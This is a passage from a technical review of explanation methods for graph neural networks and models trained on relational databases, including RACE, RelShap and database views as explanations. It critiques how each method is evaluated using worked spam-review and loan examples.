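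The experiments give little support for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the saliency results, that explainers designed for independent data do not carry over smoothly to relational models. The saliency method scored links, so it was not an ordinary feature explainer. Its AUC of 0.435 is worse than random guessing, which suggests a reversed ranking. A link that supports the prediction lowers the loss, so its gradient is negative. The paper describes rescaling the gradients to between 0 and 1 but doesn't mention reversing their sign. If the researchers kept the sign, the most helpful links received the lowest scores. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.565, almost the same as GNNExplainer's.

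The comparison also leaves out LIME. LIME cannot list r2 when it perturbs only words, but nobody tested whether it would also fail if it switched links on and off and fitted its usual linear surrogate. The invented network suggests that it would misestimate the importance of links that depend on each other, but only a direct comparison could show how much this matters in practice.

### What a mask leaves out

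Even a perfect mask only names links in one graph. Suppose r1 has three links. Two lead to r2 and r5, which are spam reviews by the same author, and one leads to r3, a genuine review of the same restaurant. Three models all label r1 as spam:

- Model A requires at least two linked spam reviews by the same author.
- Model B requires at least two linked spam reviews, whatever the type of link.
- Model C requires links to r2 and r5 in particular.

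There are eight ways to keep or cut the three links, and all three models agree on each one. They answer "spam" if the links to r2 and r5 are both present and "genuine" otherwise. GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and RelEx therefore could not tell the models apart, just as masking patches could not separate "green is left of blue" from "both blocks are present". Perturbing links shows that r2 matters, but not the rule by which it matters.

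As with the blocks, the explainer would have to add and change things as well as remove them. If it added a third spam review by the same author and cut the link to r2, models A and B would still return "spam", but model C would not. If it changed r5's link from "same author" to "same restaurant", model B would still return "spam", but model A would not.

Ying and colleagues note that GNNExplainer can use a separate mask for each type of link. The display could then label both links "same author", but the user still would not know whether a different type of link would have worked. They also propose combining the explanations of several nodes in a class by aligning the selected subgraphs with that of a typical node and keeping the links that most of them share. This prototype generalises beyond one node, but it is a single pattern and cannot express "at least two" or "either of these types".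 Aligning the subgraphs is also difficult when the neighbourhoods vary.

### Learning rules from relevant subgraphs

Inductive logic programming can turn selected subgraphs into general rules. *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks* (Finzel, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) proposes ranking subgraphs by the relevance that a GNN explainer gives them, then using those above a threshold as positive examples and those below it as negative ones. The learned rules describe what the relevant subgraphs have in common, and an expert can compare them with rules based on human knowledge.

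The data come from Kandinsky Patterns, artificial images of simple shapes on a grey background. Each figure used is either symmetrical about a vertical axis or clearly not, and each shape is represented as a node. Links between matching shapes are horizontal in symmetrical figures and usually diagonal in asymmetrical ones. Unlike a highlighted link, a rule can express this difference for any pair of shapes.

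The researchers simulated the relevance scores instead of taking them from an actual explainer. They assumed that a good network would, for example, give horizontal links more relevance in symmetrical figures. They report that the rule learner could extract the relevant concepts, but since they had built those concepts into the scores, the result shows only that the learner can recover them. With a real network, any error in the explainer's scores would also carry over into the rules, because the rules separate more relevant subgraphs from less relevant ones.

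### Deleting a whole type of link

*RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) tests which types of link matter by deleting all links of one or more types and checking whether the predicted class changes. It tries all 2ᴷ combinations of K types, which took about ten seconds for ten types. For each node, it returns the smallest set of types whose deletion changes the class. If several sets tie, it chooses the one with the fewest links near the node. If no set changes the class, RACE reports that.

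For r1, deleting all same-author links might change the prediction, while deleting all same-restaurant links might not. This result would distinguish model A from model B if r1 had spam neighbours of both types, but it would not show how many spam reviews by the same author the model requires.

Deleting more links can reverse a change in the prediction. Suppose the wording of r1 adds 0.2 to the log-odds of spam, same-author links add 1.6, and same-restaurant links subtract 1.0. The total is 0.8, so the model predicts spam. Deleting the same-author links lowers the total to −0.8, which changes the prediction. Deleting the same-restaurant links as well raises it to 0.2, and the model predicts spam again. Yao and Zhao found such cases in ACM, a network of scientific papers. Deleting some combination of link types changed the prediction for 18% of the correctly classified papers, while deleting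 every link changed it for only 14%.

For most papers, deleting no combination of link types changed the prediction. Some deletion changed it for 18% of papers on ACM, 34% on a network derived from Cora, and 17% on ogbn-mag, another collection of papers. Each of these networks had two types of link, and with four types on ogbn-mag the share rose to 27%. If no deletion changes the prediction, the paper's own features are enough to keep its class.

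On ACM, co-authorship links alone changed the prediction for 15.0% of papers, and shared-keyword links alone did so for 3.3%. The results for Cora are harder to interpret because one type of link is citation and the other joins papers that have a common neighbour. Yao and Zhao's search can delete all the citations and keep the common-neighbour links, a combination that no real set of papers could have if those links were computed from the citations.

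RACE then restores links one at a time, as long as the prediction stays changed, so that the user sees a smaller set of masked links. For papers without an answer at the level of types, it searches for individual links instead. Counting both kinds of answer, RACE changed the prediction for 22.4% of papers on ACM, 48.4% on Cora and 18.2% on ogbn-mag, which was 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points more than the best competing method, CF². After correction for the number of comparisons, the highest p-value was 0.062, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05.

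The advantage is also smaller than CF²'s own variation. According to Yao and Zhao, runs of CF² that differed only in random ordering changed the prediction for 21.6% or 27.6% of papers on ACM, and for 45.2% or 68.7% on Cora. The higher figure exceeds RACE's on both datasets. A better argument for RACE is that it always gives the same answer about types for a given network.

### Planted answers

Most of these comparisons depend on knowing the correct explanation. Ying and colleagues introduced a popular way to get one. They attached 80 small "houses" of five nodes to a random graph and trained a GNN to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. The six links of the house count as the correct explanation. On four artificial graphs of this kind, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives. But the researchers set the explanation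 to the same size as the correct one, which no user would know in advance.

The network also may not use the whole planted structure to classify a node. The top of a house is linked to two middle nodes, each middle node is linked to a bottom node, and the two bottom nodes are linked to each other. In a two-layer network that simply adds up messages, information can cross only two links, so a message along the bottom link can't reach the top node. The network could still classify the top node correctly from the other links. An explainer that left out the bottom link would then be right about the network but lose points in the test.

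The rule-based model in the RelEx experiments has the same problem, although its rules are known. The rules pass a node's class to nodes one, two or three links away, and none is defined in terms of a grid or a tree. The model classifies a grid node correctly because nearby nodes with known classes are mostly in the same grid. The score of 0.708 therefore measures how well RelEx-Sigmoid's links match the grid or other planted structure rather than the rules. Zhang and colleagues could have compared the masks with the rules' effects.

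Domain knowledge can similarly mislead. Yuan and colleagues, who treat planted structures as only approximations of the truth, also judged SubgraphX on MUTAG by whether it highlighted carbon rings and NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutations. But all 188 molecules in the dataset are aromatic or heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so each contains a ring and an NO₂ group, and the presence of these structures cannot separate the molecules that cause mutations from those that don't. A network might use the number of rings or their arrangement, which a highlighted ring would not show.

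Yao and Zhao use an artificial dataset with known causes to measure separately how often the search identifies the type of link that generated the labels and how often it identifies the type that the trained network relies on. In one version, the network could not learn the cause, and its accuracy was 25%, which is chance with four classes. The search rarely identified the true cause in that version, but a correct explainer would not have identified it either, because the network did not use it.

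The same study shows that a minimal answer can also mislead. Simpler search methods found the true cause more often than the exact search did. When deleting either the cause or an irrelevant type of link would change the prediction, the exact search returns whichever has fewer links, which may be the irrelevant type. That answer is still true of the network, because the deletion does change the prediction, but it is not the reason a user would expect.

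Tests based on removal need no planted answer, but their results depend on what the researchers remove. If one linked spam review is enough for the prediction and r1 has two, the link to r2 passes a test that keeps only that link, because it is sufficient, but fails a test that removes it, because it is not necessary. Yao and Zhao report both measures. On their three main datasets, when deleting the types of link that RACE had selected changed the prediction, keeping only those types preserved it in 86% to 96% of cases.

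Infidelity is also biased, because it adds up the scores of the removed links. Suppose a prediction needs two links and its score falls from 1 to 0 if either is missing. A mask that correctly gives both links a 1 predicts a fall of 2 when both are removed, but the actual fall is 1. If the test removes each link alone and both together equally often, this mask has an infidelity of 0.33. Giving each link two thirds would reduce it to 0.11. Infidelity therefore gives better scores to the kind of explanation that LIME's linear surrogate produces, even when the links work only in combination.

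## Explaining models trained on relational databases

The loan model described at the start learned from a single table that a query had built from two. Most people call this step flattening, but its formal name is propositionalization, the term Škrlj and Lavrač use in *Towards Explainable Relational Boosting via Propositionalization*.

### What flattening removes

In the flattened loan table, applicant a27 is 35, "middle" and self-employed, with a total of 119. The analyst drops the applicant's identifier before training because it should not influence the prediction.

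The original database contained rules about these values. One is a functional dependency, which means that the value of one column determines the value of another. Here, age determines life stage, because every 35-year-old in the data is "middle" and every 63-year-old is "older". Lee and colleagues also describe domain constraints (a customer in North America pays in US dollars, Canadian dollars or Mexican pesos) and denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values. The flattened rows still satisfy these rules, but the table does not list them.

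Kernel SHAP, the most widely used version of SHAP, estimates its scores by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. To estimate what a27's age contributes, it keeps some of his values and takes the rest from other applicants. If it keeps only his age and takes the rest from a29, who is 63, the result is a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". No such person can exist in the data, but the model still returns a prediction.

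These predictions affect the explanation. For an XGBoost model, Kernel SHAP gave a27's life stage a score of +0.2299, the highest of the four features. When Lee and colleagues enforced the dependency, life stage scored 0 and age ranked first. They used every subset of features and every available background row in both calculations, so sampling did not cause the difference.

### Filling in only possible values

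Lee and colleagues' method, RelShap, collects rules from three sources. It takes keys from the database schema and other rules from the query, such as that each applicant has exactly one total. It also searches the flattened data for further dependencies, by default those in which one or two columns determine the value of another. Users can review the rules before RelShap applies them.

The table shows how the rules change the input when only a27's age is kept and a29 supplies the missing values.

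| Rules applied | Age | Life stage | Employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kernel SHAP) | 35 | older | unemployed | 114 |
| Functional dependencies | 35 | middle | unemployed | 114 |
| Dependencies and provenance | 35 | middle | self-employed | 119 |

Provenance is the record of which original rows a flattened row came from. Applicant a27 is the only one aged 35, so his age identifies him and RelShap can restore the rest of his values. Two applicants are 63, so age alone doesn't identify either of them. Both are unemployed, however, so a relaxed setting still restores their employment status but leaves their totals undetermined.

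A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders in which the features could be restored. In half of these orders, age comes before life stage, so RelShap has already filled in the correct life stage and restoring it changes nothing. Those orders contribute 0 to life stage's score. For a27, the remaining orders also contributed 0 overall, but Lee and colleagues caution that this need not happen in other cases.

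The dependency also saves queries. Keeping age alone produces the same inputs as keeping age and life stage, so RelShap treats the two subsets as one and reuses the stored answer. With four features, this cuts the number of subsets from 16 to 12. Merging subsets this way doesn't change the scores.

The paper is less clear about what happens when life stage is kept and age is missing. Its formal definition allows only ages that fit the life stage. But a small example in an appendix draws the missing value from the whole population, which would bring back impossible pairs. The paper reports no impossible inputs in its main test, so RelShap cannot have filled in age that way there.

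Provenance can also give one column credit for the effects of others. Each of the six applicants printed in the paper has a different total, so a total identifies its applicant, just as a27's age does. If RelShap kept only the total of 119, it would restore a27's entire row, and the total would get credit for effects that come from age or employment. The same would happen with any column that has a different value in every row, even if the model barely used it.

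### The RelShap tests

For a test with a known answer, Lee and colleagues wrote a predictor with two inputs, age and life stage. It returns 1 if the applicant is over 50 and 0 otherwise. If the age and life stage are inconsistent, it adds a number δ times an amount that depends on the life stage. Real applicants never have inconsistent values, so only age affects their predictions.

As δ rose from 0 to 10, Kernel SHAP increasingly ranked life stage above age. It broke the dependency in 31.8% of the feature subsets it evaluated. Two methods designed to generate realistic inputs broke it less often. Conditional SHAP, which estimates how the features vary together, broke it in 4.8% of subsets, and ManifoldShap, which avoids regions far from the data, did so in 5.1%. Both still ranked life stage first for many applicants. RelShap never broke the dependency and always ranked age first.

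Lee and colleagues also used nine datasets, four types of model and three ways of estimating Shapley values. Five of the datasets were ordinary tables that they had split into related ones. On datasets without domain or denial constraints, 64–74% of the subsets broke at least one functional dependency, depending on the estimator. When subsets that broke provenance rules were also counted, the figure was 82–93%. These are percentages of subsets, so they do not show what share of individual inputs was impossible.

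Impossible inputs matter only if they change the explanation. With all the rules in force, the average Jaccard distance between the top three features of the standard method and those of RelShap was 0.43. Two lists that share two of their three features have a distance of 0.5, so the lists typically differed by roughly one feature. Lee and colleagues describe such shifts as well beyond random changes in ranking, but the average was only 0.036 above their baseline for random changes, and with strict provenance rules it was 0.023 below that baseline. Nobody knows the correct explanations for these datasets, so the changes are not necessarily improvements. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

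### The same fault in LIME

LIME's table version also creates impossible rows, and does so more readily than Kernel SHAP, because it draws each column independently. When Kernel SHAP replaces both age and life stage, it takes the two values from the same person, so the pair remains possible.

An invented model shows how impossible rows affect LIME's weights. Age comes in three equally common bands, one for each life stage. The model returns 1 for the oldest band and 0 for the others, and adds 1 if the band and the life stage do not match. For an applicant in the middle band, LIME with its default kernel would give age a weight of −0.66 and life stage a weight of −0.16, and the life stage weight would come entirely from mismatched rows, which cannot exist.

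If LIME used only possible rows, then in every row age and life stage would either both match the applicant's or both differ. The two columns would be identical in the surrogate's input, so ridge regression would give each a weight of −0.25. It would give the same weights for a model that read only life stage and returned 1 for "older". Only an impossible row, such as a middle-aged person labelled "older", can show which of the two columns the model reads.

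### The case for impossible inputs

Some researchers therefore defend such inputs. Lee and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They cite Janzing and colleagues (2020), who treat a missing feature as an intervention, as if somebody had changed its value and left the others alone. A program will accept any combination of values, so its response to each one is a fact about the program.

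The following example adapts one from Lee and colleagues' appendix. Let X₁ be a whole number from 1 to 8, each equally likely, and let X₂ be half of X₁, rounded up. Suppose the model returns X₂. Its average output is 2.5. For X₁ = 8 and X₂ = 4 it returns 4, so the scores have to account for a difference of 1.5.

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0 | 1.5 |
| With the dependency enforced | 0.75 | 0.75 |

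Kernel SHAP correctly identifies which input the model uses. Enforcing the dependency gives half the credit to X₁, which the model never uses. That score would mislead a programmer looking for a fault. But an auditor who wants to know whether age influences loan decisions might prefer that score, because the decisions of a model that uses only life stage still vary with age.

The test with the artificial predictor does not settle this disagreement. It counts life stage as irrelevant because the predictor uses it only for impossible inputs. Someone who wants to know what the predictor computes could reply that Kernel SHAP correctly detected the extra term. That term could also matter in practice if a clerk entered the wrong life stage on an application.

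### Models that read the tables directly

Flattening can also remove information that a model needs. For example, a total of 119 could come from a27's three transactions or from a single transaction of 119. *Relational Task Generation Language* (Kolesnichenko, Peleška and Šír, 2026) argues that joining and summarising tables inevitably discards information.

*Relational Deep Learning* (2023) proposes training neural networks directly on a database's linked tables. Each row becomes a node in a graph, and each foreign key, a reference to a row in another table, becomes a link. *RelBench* (2024) provides databases and prediction tasks for such models.

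Lee and colleagues argue that explanations of these models must still assign scores to individual features, and so face the same problem as those for flattened tables. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compare four methods that produce such scores. Unlike LIME, all four measure a column's importance across many predictions:

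- Column ablation replaces one column with its mean or most common value and records how much the predictions change on average.
- Monte Carlo Shapley restores columns in random orders and averages the effect of each.
- Kernel SHAP estimates the same Shapley values with a weighted linear fit.
- Mask learning looks for a small set of columns that together preserve the predictions, and gives each column a strength between 0 and 1.

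Levi-Yosefi and colleagues prove that computing the exact Shapley values is #P-hard, even for a linear model on a single table. It is therefore at least as hard as counting how many subsets of a list of numbers add up to a given total. The difficulty comes from measuring the absolute size of each change. Suppose column A raises a prediction by 3 compared with its replacement value, and column B lowers it by 3. Replacing either column alone changes the prediction by 3, but replacing both leaves it unchanged. The effect of one column therefore depends on the sum of the others' effects, which differs from subset to subset.

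In this example, ablation gives A and B a score of 3 each, while both Shapley values are 0. So the two methods can, in principle, disagree completely.

The explanation methods often agreed in practice. The experiments used databases about clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, with one regression task (predicting a number) and one classification task for each. Each task was used to train both a graph neural network and a graph transformer. In regression, ablation and the two Shapley methods ranked the columns very similarly. For example, when explaining the transformer's predictions of a driver's average finishing position, every method scored the column of past finishing positions highest. The methods agreed much less in classification, and the type of task affected agreement more than the type of network did.

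Ablation was also the fastest, with a median speed 9.3 times that of Kernel SHAP, which was 37 times as fast as Monte Carlo sampling. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest that ablation can often replace the Shapley methods. Their results support this for regression, but for classification users would have to check whether the methods agree.

Even the two Shapley methods sometimes ranked columns differently, although both estimate the same values. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues checked that the estimates had stabilised and attribute the differences to how each method works. But both should reach the same values with enough samples, so at least one must still have been inaccurate.

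Mask learning differed most from the other three methods, partly because it gave many columns the maximum score. This does not make it wrong, because a set of columns can be enough to preserve the predictions even if some of them have little effect alone. On one clinical-trial task, its top 20% of columns differed noticeably from Kernel SHAP's, but both sets preserved the predictions about equally well. The comparison slightly favours the other methods, because they use the same replacement values as the evaluation, while mask learning takes its replacements from other rows.

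Levi-Yosefi and colleagues exclude keys from all these scores because changing a key changes which rows are linked, not just a value. The scores therefore show which columns matter, but not which links. Suppose a spam model uses a table of reviews that has a spam-status column and foreign keys to tables of authors and restaurants. A high score for spam status would not show whether the model uses the status of other reviews by the same author or of other reviews of the same restaurant. A useful explanation of the prediction for the suspect review r1 would need to make that distinction.

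### Views as explanations

A database view is a saved query that selects or combines parts of a database. Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues (2025), in *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, use views as explanations. Their idea is that if a view contains what the model relies on, scrambling the rest of the database should leave the predictions almost unchanged. They call this soft determinacy and look for the set of views E that minimises

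dev(E) + λ · cost(E)

Here dev(E) is the average difference between the original predictions and those on scrambled databases in which the views in E are unchanged. The cost is the number of columns, joins or conditions in the explanation, and λ sets how much a short explanation is worth. Rissaki and colleagues use three kinds of view:

- A column view lists the important columns.
- A join view names a foreign key that connects two tables.
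- A filter view selects the rows that meet a condition.

Rissaki and colleagues scramble a link by drawing each reference again at random, rather than shuffling the existing references. Suppose six orders refer to three customers, and four of the orders refer to customer 1. Shuffling the references would still leave customer 1 with four orders, so a model that only counted each customer's orders would give the same predictions as before.

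In the first example, a table R is linked to two others, S and T. One model must predict whether an R row has at least three linked S rows with a flag set to true. Another must predict whether the row has at least three linked S rows, whatever their flags. For the first model, the method finds the flag column and the join between R and S. For the second, it finds only the join. A ranking of columns would give every column a score near zero for the second model, leaving the model's accuracy unexplained.

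They repeated this with a database of clinical trials that has 15 tables and almost six million rows. They changed the outcome of each trial so that it depended only on whether the trial had more than one sponsor. The column view was empty, and the join view showed the link between trials and sponsors.

Filter views can locate a fault within a column. In another experiment, the researchers added reviewers' ratings to the database, but only the ratings in three of ten categories revealed the outcome. The column view identified the ratings and their category as important, and the filter view identified exactly those three categories. An analyst could then remove the ratings in those categories and keep the others.

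The definition works for any model, but trying every possible set of views would take too long. For graph neural networks, Rissaki and colleagues learn masks using the network's gradients, which makes this version model-specific. On joins, the masks were barely more accurate than a step-by-step search that only queries the model. The average deviation was 0.137 for the masks and 0.140 for the search, and the masks did better in 15 of 28 comparisons. The main advantage of the masks was speed, since they took about 100 seconds and the search took more than 2,000.

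The researchers also trained new models using only the data that the explanations selected. In nine of ten classification tasks, the AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) changed by less than five points. In the tenth, it fell from 76.5 to 67.3. This shows that the selected data are usually enough for the task, though a new model may use them differently from the original one.

Scrambling can also bring back the impossible inputs that RelShap avoids. If a column view contains age but not life stage, the method shuffles life stage among the applicants, and some 35-year-olds get the life stage "older". Rissaki and colleagues compared shuffling the unimportant columns together with shuffling each one separately and found little difference. But neither version preserves a dependency between a column in the view and one outside it.

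A join view is also less specific than the rule it is meant to explain. In the example with R and S, Rissaki and colleagues conclude that the second model counts linked rows, which they know because they designed the task. The same view would fit a model that requires one linked row, three, or an even number, since random links would disturb the predictions of all these models. A view would need a count to express "at least three", and Rissaki and colleagues leave such views to future work.

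Their experiments also cover only explanations of a model's overall behaviour. The definition does allow views for a single prediction, and one for r1 could read:

`select * from Reviews where Reviews.author = r1.author`

This view would contain r2 and state why it is relevant. Rissaki and colleagues have not yet developed a method for finding such views.
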